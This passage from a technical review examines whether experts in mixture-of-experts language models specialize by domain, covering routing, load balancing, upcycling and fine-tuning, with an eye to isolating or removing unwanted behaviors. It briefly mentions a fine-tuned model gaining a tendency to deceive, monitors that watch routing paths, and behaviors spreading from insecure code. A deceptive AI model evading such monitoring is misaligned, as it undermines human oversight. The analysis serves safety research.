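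To find the categories they used sparse autoencoders. Models represent more properties than a hidden state has entries, so a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original from that list. For OLMoE, the autoencoder turns 2,048 numbers into 32,768, of which at most 32 are nonzero for any token. Each position in the long list is a feature. If z_f is the strength of feature f and d_f is the direction that the autoencoder has learned for it, then

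x ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

where b is a constant vector. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is strong. One feature in gpt-oss-20b, for example, responds to "bruise" and other words for injuries.

Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature helps each expert get selected. Suppose an expert's logit is 0.3 above the cutoff for running, and one feature contributes 0.5 to that margin. Without the feature, the expert would fall 0.2 short and another would run instead. For each expert, they ranked features by how much more each one helped on tokens where the expert ran than on tokens where it didn't, and took the top 20. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

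If an expert served one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one group. If the features were a random draw from 50 equally large groups, they would fall into about 16.6, since

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested of each model. Experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from limited to a single theme. One expert in gpt-oss-20b combined injuries, programming notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

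Both reference points are open to question. A true medical expert might have features in several of the 50 groups, such as those for drugs, organs and symptoms, so requiring a single group is strict. On the other hand, the figure for chance would be below 16.6 if the groups were unequal in size. The rule that each feature could belong to only one expert may also have affected the lists, because it removes features that several experts share. An expert that combines bruises with resistors still doesn't look like a domain expert, but the averages don't measure precisely how mixed experts are.

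Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. The first is that an expert can represent more features if they are unrelated. Two features that rarely occur together can share the same neurons with little interference, because when one is present the other is usually absent. Anatomy and disease often occur together, so they would interfere with each other more than bruises and resistors would.

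Their second reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains text on only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly across experts forces the router to split each subject among many of them. Over many batches, each expert therefore receives parts of many subjects. Unless the balancing worked on smaller portions of text, this argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose training batches of four million tokens would normally include many subjects.

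The disagreement with Herbst and colleagues is direct, because Lasy and colleagues tested the earlier labeling method on their own terms. A language model received an expert's description and had to decide whether the expert had run on marked words in a passage. Only 15 of every 100 passages were positive. These are the average F1 scores:

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
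| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| A list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A label from the passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A description built from sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row uses the method of Herbst and colleagues, whose labels scored above 0.8 in their own test. That test was easier because half of its passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67, and because the positive passages were those that activated the expert most strongly. In the harder test, the labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

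A label based on an expert's peaks can describe those peaks accurately but miss most of what the expert does. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts for each token, so the average expert processes 6.25% of all tokens. Iranian districts make up far less than 6% of ordinary text, so unless the expert labeled for them runs much less often than average, most of the tokens it processes must be about other things. Its outputs for those tokens might be small, in which case removing the expert would do little harm beyond its labeled task. We can't determine this from the scores in the table, because they measure how often an expert runs, not how much it adds.

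Selective use depends on everything an expert processes, so the broader measure is the relevant one. Lasy and colleagues argue that reports of experts for particular languages, code or refusals show that an expert takes part in a behavior, but not what else it does. If they are right about how mixed experts are, switching one off to remove a behavior would usually also remove unrelated abilities.

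### A core that serves every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* proposes that a few experts in each layer, which it calls the "standing committee", do much of the computation regardless of subject. The study covers OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and sorts the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law.

The study identifies the group in three steps. It first averages the router's weight for each expert over all the questions in a domain, and ranks the experts by this average. It then keeps only the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. With nine domains, that means at least eight. Finally, it discards any expert if another candidate has both a better average rank and a lower variance in rank. For example, if expert A has an average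 rank of 2 with a variance of 1, B has 3 with a variance of 0.5, and C has 4 with a variance of 2, the study keeps A and B because neither beats the other on both measures, and discards C because A beats it on both.

The groups that remain have two to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, when an even share would be 6.25%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, so a built-in core did not stop another from forming among the routed experts. In Qwen, the groups received between 51% and 67% of the weight in the three layers that the study highlights. In OLMoE, they received 30 to 44%, still a large share.

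Unless otherwise stated, these figures come from the router's weights at only the last token of each input. Exam questions on different subjects tend to end in similar ways, and a model about to choose between A, B, C and D is in much the same position each time. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated prompts used nearly the same experts in deep layers for a similar reason. Load balancing also discourages such heavy concentration across ordinary text as a whole. The study also reports supplementary results on web text, but its main percentages probably overstate how much of a model's everyday work the core does.

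Membership also depends on how many experts OLMoE runs. When the study reduced that number from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained in the group, and with four experts 17% did. A small central group appeared at every setting, but its members changed.

The study also found that the words "which", "what", "suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same core experts in several domains. Its explanation is that the core handles reasoning and grammar while other experts supply knowledge. But a router that mostly sorted tokens by word would produce the same pattern, because these words occur in every domain.

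Its experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite gives stronger evidence that the core matters. The researchers blocked the core experts in one layer at a time, redistributed their weight to the other experts, and reran the exam.

| Layer with its core blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

With the core of layer 26 blocked, about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That looks more like a broken answering procedure than lost knowledge. The paper acknowledges that it did not systematically block equally busy experts outside the core for comparison, so we can't say how much of the damage was specific to these experts.

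Core experts would be much like shared parameters for the purpose of isolating a behavior. A disposition trained into them could affect every subject, and removing them would damage far more than that disposition. Experts outside the core are not obviously better targets, because the study found that technical terms such as chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread across many of them, depending on context.

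### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues asked which neurons matter to each domain, wherever in a layer they happen to be. Their importance score measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream over a body of text. If p(t) is the gate weight of the neuron's expert for token t, the score is

importance = ‖w‖ · √( Σ [p(t)a(t)]² )

where a(t) is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its output vector, and the sum runs over all tokens. A neuron with an output vector of length 2 that contributes on only two tokens, with p·a equal to 0.3 and 0.4, has an importance of 2 × √0.25 = 1.

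They computed this for six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text. All but code came in two formats, running text and multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups. For each group they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Sets from two separate samples of the same group overlapped by 58 to 74%, depending on the model, and sets from different groups by 15 to 24%. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

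Two domains that use the same expert depend partly on different neurons within it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets of important neurons for different domains overlapped by only 16%. Routing alone doesn't explain this low overlap. If a domain affected only how often each expert ran, the neurons inside an expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain, and the sets could overlap by up to 29%.

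These sets depend on the format of a text as well as its subject, so "domain" is a slightly loose name for what separates them. The sets for questions and running text on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, while the sets for two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60%.

#### The shared-word control

Differences in vocabulary could explain these sets, just as they can explain an expert's apparent preference for a subject. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tokens that appeared in both samples of all nine groups. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, and they accounted for 9 to 16% of all positions in the text. Since they had to occur in both Chinese text and code, they were probably mostly punctuation and similar symbols. The table gives the overlaps for the two models where this control changed the gap most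 and least.

| Model and tokens used | Same domain | Different domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, all tokens | 74.33% | 23.68% | 50.65 points |
| OLMoE, shared tokens only | 85.66% | 48.24% | 37.42 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all tokens | 66.40% | 19.25% | 47.15 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, shared tokens only | 72.76% | 30.05% | 42.71 points |

In OLMoE, the overlap between domains doubled when the words were the same, so vocabulary accounts for a good part of the difference. But 74% of the gap remained, as did 83 to 91% in the other five models. The same comma or digit activates different neurons in medicine and in code, and only its context can be responsible. The control covers very few tokens, and they carry little meaning of their own, so it doesn't show whether a word like "dose" would behave the same way.

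#### How the neurons are distributed over experts

To see whether each domain has its own experts, Zhou and colleagues looked at exclusive neurons, which are in the top set for only one text group. They compared a group's share of the exclusive neurons in an expert with its share in the whole layer. If code has 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, code's exclusive neurons are three times as common in that expert as expected. They called an expert "enriched" for a domain when the excess was too large to be due to chance.

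On average, 13 to 23% of a model's experts were enriched for any given domain, and they held 66 to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons. But exclusive neurons made up only 28 to 40% of a domain's top set, the neurons most important to it. In OLMoE, they made up 28% of the top set, and the enriched experts held 72% of them, so only about a fifth of the top set was both exclusive to the domain and located in its enriched experts.

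Enriched experts also run for other domains. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they handled 40% of their own domain's routing and 14% of the routing for other domains. In the older Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were about 27% and 23%. Enriched experts are used more for their own domain, clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B and barely in Qwen1.5-MoE, but they don't meet the condition of selective use in either model.

The Qwen3 figures are also hard to reconcile with the broadest conclusion of *The Illusion of Specialization*, that domain specialization is much less common than people assume. The difference between 40% and 14% means at least a quarter of a domain's routing would have to change to match the average of the others. Zhou and colleagues counted every token, while the earlier study mainly used the last one, so domains could share a common core of experts at the end of exam questions and still have clear preferences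 elsewhere.

One expert could fit all four descriptions. It might produce its largest outputs when it closes LaTeX brackets, run mostly on unrelated features, rank near the top at the end of every exam question, and contain neurons that matter only for mathematics. The disagreement is over whether one label can adequately describe an expert. The evidence favors Lasy and colleagues, because their test covered the ordinary range of tokens an expert receives. The neuron results also support them, since experts enriched for one domain still process a good deal of text from the others.

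#### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues next removed the top 10% of neurons for one domain at a time. Without the neurons for code, all six models solved at most 0.4% of the problems on two programming tests, down from between 29% and 98%. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on grade-school word problems to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test, so the losses on code and mathematics came from which neurons were removed, not how many.

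The ability disappeared, which meets half of the condition for clean removal, but the experiment tested each model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons were removed. It did not exclude neurons that other domains also use, so the models may have lost much more than programming or mathematics. Even the targeted loss can depend on format. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for Chinese running text reduced the score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 84% to 77%, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions reduced it to 37%.

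Still, neurons look like a more promising unit to remove than whole experts. A mixed expert has neurons for several domains, so removing only some of them would spare the rest. It is uncertain how much this would preserve, because most neurons are not strongly specialized. Only 10 to 24% were at least twice as important to their top text group as to the next one.

#### Stability after pretraining

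Which neurons are important changes little during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by importance before and after every stage and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. The median was above 0.99 for both OLMoE and a second model family, Instella. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, caused most of the change, with medians of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. The rankings hardly changed in the later stages, which included training on preferences between answers.

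A developer could therefore probably map a domain's neurons once and find most of them in the same places after further training of this kind. The result is much weaker evidence about dispositions. The rankings come from ordinary text on eleven kinds of material, and they measure how strongly a neuron contributes but not what it contributes. Fine-tuning could change the direction of a neuron's output vector without changing its length, and the neuron would keep its rank. Changing a few hundred of the 65,536 neurons in an OLMoE layer would also barely affect the correlation, even if those neurons gave the model a new tendency to deceive.

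### Paths through several layers

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* accepts that each expert serves unrelated purposes, which makes it hard to interpret alone, but argues that the sequence of experts a token passes through is much more specific. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, so knowing a token's top expert in one layer gives at most five bits of information. Knowing it in nine layers gives up to 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion paths.

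The layers seem to sort tokens by different properties, so their routing choices can add to one another. The part of the hidden state that determines routing in the current layer predicts a token's top expert there about 99% of the time, but its top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The part with no effect on routing in the current layer predicts the next layer's top expert 65 to 75% of the time. Earlier experts therefore seem to help produce the properties that later layers use to sort tokens.

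The finding that colons take different routes comes from 500 examples in the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before a list or quotation, and in clock times formed visibly different bundles of paths. In gpt-oss-20b, the study followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 and grouped those that had the same top expert in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

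There are so many possible paths that tokens sharing one will often be alike simply because the group is so narrow. The study partly addresses this by clustering tokens, as a stand-in for expert choices, in three ways: by the part of the hidden state that affects routing, by the part that doesn't, and by the whole. At least 95% of the groups made sense in all three cases, but their variety differed. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 different ones for the part that affects routing, 1.1 for the part that doesn't, and 1.4 for the whole. This is good evidence that routing groups different words with similar functions, but weaker evidence that paths are unusually easy to interpret, since nearly all the groups made sense in every case.

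A path, meaning the sequence of experts a token passes through, could be used selectively even if no single expert is. If harmful medical advice had its own path, a monitor could look for that path even though each expert in it also handled harmless text. Removing the behavior is harder because a path has no parameters of its own. Switching off one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b would break every path through it, or about one in 32 if the experts are used equally often, and most of those paths would be ones that unrelated words take.

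## How pretraining shapes specialization

Some of OLMoE's experts process far more of one kind of text than of another, while each of Mixtral's experts receives almost the same share of every kind. Both models use a linear router and top-k routing, so the routing rule alone can't explain the difference. The best-studied cause of such differences is load balancing, particularly the set of tokens over which training balances the experts' load.

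### Balancing over a few sequences or many

The load-balancing penalty, α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, rises when some experts receive more tokens than others, but its effect depends on which tokens the software counts. Developers train large models on many processors, each of which handles a small portion of text called a micro-batch. Each update to the model uses all the micro-batches together, called the global batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computed the penalty separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch usually holds only a few sequences, often from a single domain. If those sequences are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread their tokens evenly over all the experts.

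Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. One processor has code and another has an equal amount of text from novels. The router splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the novels evenly between experts 3 and 4, and its average probabilities match these shares.

| Tokens counted | Shares of experts 1 to 4 | N · Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 2 |
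| Novels only | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 2 |
| Both together | 25% each | 1 |

The load-balancing penalty is twice its minimum when computed per micro-batch, so training pushes the router to send a mix of code and novels to each expert. If the penalty is instead computed over both micro-batches together, it is already at its minimum, and nothing discourages the router from dividing the text by subject.

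Qiu and colleagues had the processors share counts of how often each expert ran, which requires sending only one number per expert. They then trained models of three sizes with narrow and wide balancing. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
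| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

Wide balancing also produced domain patterns. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with narrow balancing no expert exceeded 0.15 on mathematics, code or English literature. If all experts had been selected equally often, each one's frequency would have been below 0.07 in any of these models. Chinese legal, literary and instructional texts shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and few of these were among the most frequently selected for code.

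A wider scope also includes more tokens, so the benefit might come only from less noisy counts. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on a random sample of tokens from the global batch, equal in size to a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. The benefit therefore came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens.

The timing of wide balancing also mattered. Over 100,000 training steps, final perplexity was 7.199 with wide balancing from the start, 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout, and 7.283 with a switch from narrow to wide at step 10,000. Switching after only a tenth of training recovered just over half of the benefit. Routing seems to settle early. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the model's expert selections already matched its final ones, compared with 12.5% for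 random routing.

Wide balancing slows training. Developers usually place different experts on different processors, and the busiest expert holds up the rest. In the 43-billion-parameter model, wide balancing made each training step 5.8% slower, mostly because of uneven local loads. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%, with a slight loss of quality.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in a setting where they knew what good specialization should look like. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages, including Korean, Hebrew and Thai. The models had 32 experts in a single layer, with four running per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. For each expert, they measured the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, excluding tokens, such as digits, that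 occur in many languages. Across 98 configurations, the scope of balancing mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods.

This is an easy test because the languages mostly use different scripts. A router that responded only to token identity could score well on it, but could not separate medicine from law when both are in English. Falke and colleagues also trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. Wider balancing again lowered prediction error, most of all on specialized material such as scientific papers and mathematics. This is consistent with better specialization, but for these models they reported only the error and how evenly the experts were used.

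They found that the benefit disappears when training software caps the number of tokens an expert may process at a time and skips the excess, as some software does. These caps prevented specialization because a micro-batch about one subject overloads the experts for that subject.

### What balancing makes the router ignore

Wang and colleagues, whose Proposition 1 bounds how differently a router can treat similar hidden states, offer a possible explanation for the effect of batch scope. Wang and colleagues write each token's hidden state as a part μ that all tokens in the batch share plus a part ξᵢ that distinguishes token i:

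xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

The distinguishing parts average to zero over the batch. By their Proposition 2, a router trained only to balance its average probabilities must give the shared part nearly the same score for every expert, so the shared part has no effect on routing.

The proof assumes that the logits are small. In that case, if a token's logit for expert e is zₑ and its average logit over all N experts is z̄, the softmax gives expert e a probability of about

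1/N + (zₑ − z̄)/N

Averaging over the batch cancels the contributions of the ξᵢ and leaves only those of Wμ. The load is balanced when every expert's average probability is 1/N, which requires all the entries of Wμ to be equal. For example, if there are two experts and the shared part adds 0.3 to the first logit and 0.1 to the second, the average probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. If training changes both contributions to 0.2, the averages become equal, and only the differences between tokens determine which expert runs.

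The component the tokens share, μ, depends on the batch. If a batch contains only code, μ includes whatever features distinguish code from other text, and balancing pushes the router to ignore them. If the batch also contains novels and medical papers, those features belong to the ξᵢ and can still affect routing. Wang and colleagues add that μ varies between small batches, which could keep the router from settling on informative directions.

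In practice the effect should be only partial, because the router is also trained to predict text. Wang and colleagues found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b. Hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not, and the router responded less to the main shared direction than to the next two. They saw no such pattern in Moonlight 16B or Trinity Mini, which were trained without a balancing penalty. Both models were also trained with a different algorithm, Muon, which weakens the comparison. In Trinity Mini the hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress.

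Experts can also specialize more when the router ignores what tokens have in common, provided that the tokens are varied enough. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) argue that structure common to all tokens normally dominates routing. Their router scores each expert by how much better it matches the current token than it matches a running average of the layer's hidden states. This raised average accuracy on nine reasoning tests by 0.67 to 1.77 points, while using 2.9% more parameters and 2.6% more computation per token. The boundaries between experts followed linguistic structure more closely than in a standard model, but this does not mean that experts specialized by subject.

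### Copies of a dense model, and the number of experts

Mixtral's weak domain patterns may have a different cause. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral began as a conversion of Mistral, a dense model, and that this limited how far its experts could specialize. Wang and colleagues also consider this likely.

*Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes the basic method of conversion. The developer copies the dense model's attention, embeddings and other shared parameters, makes every expert in a layer a copy of the original feed-forward network, adds a router with random weights, and continues training. At first all the experts compute the same function E. If the gate weights add up to 1, then

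y = Σ gᵢE(x) = E(x)

whichever experts the router selects. The copies can grow apart only because they receive different tokens and gate weights. If narrow balancing also gives each of them a similar mix of subjects, they have little reason to specialize by subject.

Some evidence supports this account. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) replaced part of each copy's weights with new random values before further training, and found domain specialization in layers throughout the network. *SPRI* (2026) lists several other attempts to make the copies less alike, including adding noise. But conversion is only a suggested cause in Mixtral's case, because OLMoE and Mixtral also differ in their training data and in the number and size of their experts. Settling the question would require training a version of Mixtral from scratch on the same text.

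Making experts different also doesn't necessarily confine each subject to its own experts. *DivMoE* (2026) groups its experts by domain but lets each token use at most one expert per group. A code token therefore also runs experts from groups such as mathematics or science, though usually with lower gate weights.

The number of experts matters too, because balancing load evenly across experts limits how much of one expert's load can come from a single domain. If medicine made up 5% of the text and one expert received every medical token, those tokens would make up only 20% of its load in Mixtral, but 40% in OLMoE and 80% in a model that runs 8 of 128 experts.

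Falke and colleagues varied the size of experts separately by splitting each into two or four smaller ones and running proportionally more of them. With smaller experts, the models with the lowest prediction error used their experts less evenly and specialized more. Smaller experts thus seem to make specialization more useful, at least when the domains are languages.

### A pool of experts for each document

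Wide balancing allows subjects to separate but doesn't require it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added a requirement that needs no subject labels. They assume that the tokens in a document usually belong to one domain, so during training they restrict all of a document's tokens to the same pool of experts. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), Fan and colleagues used a stricter rule in 2024, sending every token in a sequence to the same expert, and found that experts specialized in topics more than in surface grammar.

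EMO, the resulting model, first computes the router's probabilities pₜ over all the routed experts for each of a document's T tokens. It averages them and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the pool D:

D = Top-d( (1/T) Σ pₜ )

It then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ_{j in D} pₜ(j) for each expert i in D

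Each token uses the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. For example, a model with four experts might process a three-token document with a pool of two experts, running one expert per token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

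The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. Ordinary routing would send the third token to expert 2, but that expert is outside the pool. The token goes to expert 3 instead, with a rescaled probability of 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

The pool size d determines how strict the rule is. If d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts, and if d equals the number of routed experts, the rule has no effect. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when it could use 32 experts per layer but 33.6% when it could use all 128. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore drew a new d at random for each document, from k to the number of routed experts. With this change, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts per layer and 38.1% with all 128.

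Balancing expert use within each micro-batch spreads a document's tokens over all experts, which conflicts with having those tokens share a small pool. This made EMO's training unstable, so Wang, Bhagia and Min computed the balancing penalty across processors, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed. Each document could then use few experts while the documents together used all of them.

#### What the groups specialize in

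The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts run per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on a trillion tokens, and they trained a standard model with the same design on the same data.

To compare EMO with the standard model, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by their routing probabilities. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered over many groups. In EMO, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same group. EMO's training rule forces a document's tokens to share experts, so some of this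 is inevitable. The grouping of separate documents by subject is more informative, because the rule does not force two documents about health to use the same pool of experts.

They also compared average expert use across 24 subjects that other researchers had defined. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO, most scored below 0.4, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

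#### Keeping only some of the experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min then tested whether a model could answer questions on a subject using only that subject's experts. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a small set of examples and kept only the highest-ranked ones in each layer. With 25% of the experts kept, EMO's average score fell by about one percentage point and the standard model's by about ten. With 12.5% kept, the losses were about three and fifteen points. The larger loss took the standard model from 42.4% to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

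This is strong evidence that EMO concentrates what a subject needs in a small group of experts, but it does not show that the other experts lack the same knowledge. A model that can answer medical questions with a quarter of its experts might still answer many of them after losing that quarter. Testing whether medical knowledge can be removed cleanly would require discarding the medical experts and testing the remaining model on medicine and everything else. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers of children's products could switch off expert groups associated with gambling or adult content, but they did not test this.

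A developer can add some of this structure late in training. One standard model was trained with the pool rule only for its final 50 billion tokens. Keeping 25% of its experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with ten points for the standard model without the rule and one point for EMO.

The full EMO model was slightly weaker overall than the standard model, scoring 0.4 points higher on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the four other sets of tests, including GSM8K. Its small groups of experts also did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous category than small models trained from scratch, which would be expected if each group serves a limited range of subjects.

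### Rewarding separation between labeled domains

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, took a more direct approach. They labeled each training sequence with its domain and added a penalty that is high when two domains use similar experts. For each domain in a batch, they averaged the router's probabilities over all its tokens. They then measured how far apart each pair of averages was by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, D_JS, which is zero for identical averages and ln 2, about 0.69, when two domains have no experts in common. The penalty is the average over all pairs of

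−log(D_JS + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, that keeps the logarithm finite. A pair with identical routing adds about 18.4, and a pair with no experts in common adds about 0.37.

They also show that the total variety of routing in a batch splits exactly into two parts:

D_total = D_inter + D_intra

D_inter measures how much each domain's average differs from the overall average, and D_intra measures how much tokens differ from their own domain's average. Load balancing encourages total variety, and the new penalty shifts more of that variety into differences between domains.

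Li and colleagues trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics. One version used these three sources as labels, and another used 49 labels, with 24 topics in each language plus mathematics. The largest model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 35.59 without labels to 36.34 with three and 36.65 with 49. The smallest model did slightly worse with three labels than with none.

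To test whether the experts had become more distinct, the researchers randomly shuffled the rows of one layer's router, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. This usually did more harm in the models trained with the penalty, especially in layer 4 of the version with 49 labels, so their experts were less interchangeable. Activation maps also showed less overlap between the experts used for English, Chinese and mathematics. But these comparisons covered only the three broad sources, so they don't show how well the 48 finer topics separated.

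With 49 labels, the calculation slowed training of the largest model by about 2%, from 5,070 to 4,960 tokens per second per processor. Labeling the data was a larger burden because it required separate topic classifiers for English and Chinese. EMO uses document boundaries instead of these labels.

### Subjects are not dispositions

Both methods group text by subject or source, and neither trains the router to separate honest text from dishonest text on the same subject. An accurate and a misleading article about the same drug would probably get similar pools in EMO, and would carry the same topic label under the method of Li and colleagues. If an article quotes a false claim and then corrects it, EMO requires the claim and the correction to share a pool.

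Stronger separation by subject could even make dispositions harder to distinguish by routing. If differences between domains account for more of the total variation in routing, less is left for differences within a domain, such as any between honest and dishonest medical advice. Neither study measured this.

Routing subjects to different experts might still limit how far a behavior learned from insecure code spreads. But however well the routed experts are divided by subject, the behavior could reach other subjects through the attention layers in both designs and through EMO's shared expert.

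## Where a fine-tuning update goes

During fine-tuning, routing limits which experts a given token can change. It doesn't limit changes to the attention layers, and other text can still be routed to the changed experts later.

### Which weights a token can change

Training measures the model's error on its examples as a single number, the loss. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves the weight the opposite way. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradients for one token in one mixture-of-experts layer with output y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x). Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of rates at which expert i's output changes with each of its weights. The gradient for the weights of expert i is then

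gᵢJᵢᵀδ if the router selected expert i, and 0 if it did not.

In the earlier example with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, expert 1 receives 2.7 times as much gradient as expert 2, other things being equal. Experts 3 and 4 receive none.

A small gradient can still lead to a large change in an expert. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so an expert with consistently low gate weights can move about as far as one with high gate weights. Even an expert with no gradient can change slightly, because many algorithms carry over momentum from earlier steps and shrink every weight a little at each step. The shrinkage is usually tiny. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it comes to 0.1% over 1,000 steps. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes an algorithm that avoids both effects by not updating an expert in any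 step in which it receives no tokens.

The zero in the formula applies to one token, and Jin and colleagues point out that other tokens can still train the same expert. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, evenly and at random, the chance that a given expert receives none of 50 tokens is (15/16)⁵⁰, or 4%. For 200 tokens, it is about one in 400,000. Real routing is less even, so some experts will receive very little of a narrow training set, but ordinary fine-tuning data contains millions of tokens and will reach most experts.

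Common LoRA settings don't restrict the update to particular experts either. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied LoRA to all the linear layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which added trainable matrices to every expert. They trained about 2.6 billion parameters, or 8.4% of the model's total.

The shared parameters receive gradient from every token. If an expert processes 6.25% of the training tokens, the attention matrices in the same layer receive gradient from 16 times as many. The embedding table is a partial exception, because the row for a token changes only when that token appears in the training text. But any later text that contains the token uses the changed row, whatever the text is about.

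#### The router's own weights

Unless the developer freezes it, the router changes too. Let aᵢ = δ · Eᵢ(x), which is negative if adding more of expert i's output would lower the loss. Let ā be the average of these values over the selected experts, weighted by their gate weights. The gradient for the logit of a selected expert is

gᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

If a₁ is −1 and a₂ is 1 in the example, ā is −0.46. The gradients are then −0.39 for the first logit and 0.39 for the second, so training raises the first and lowers the second, shifting the router toward the selected expert that helped more.

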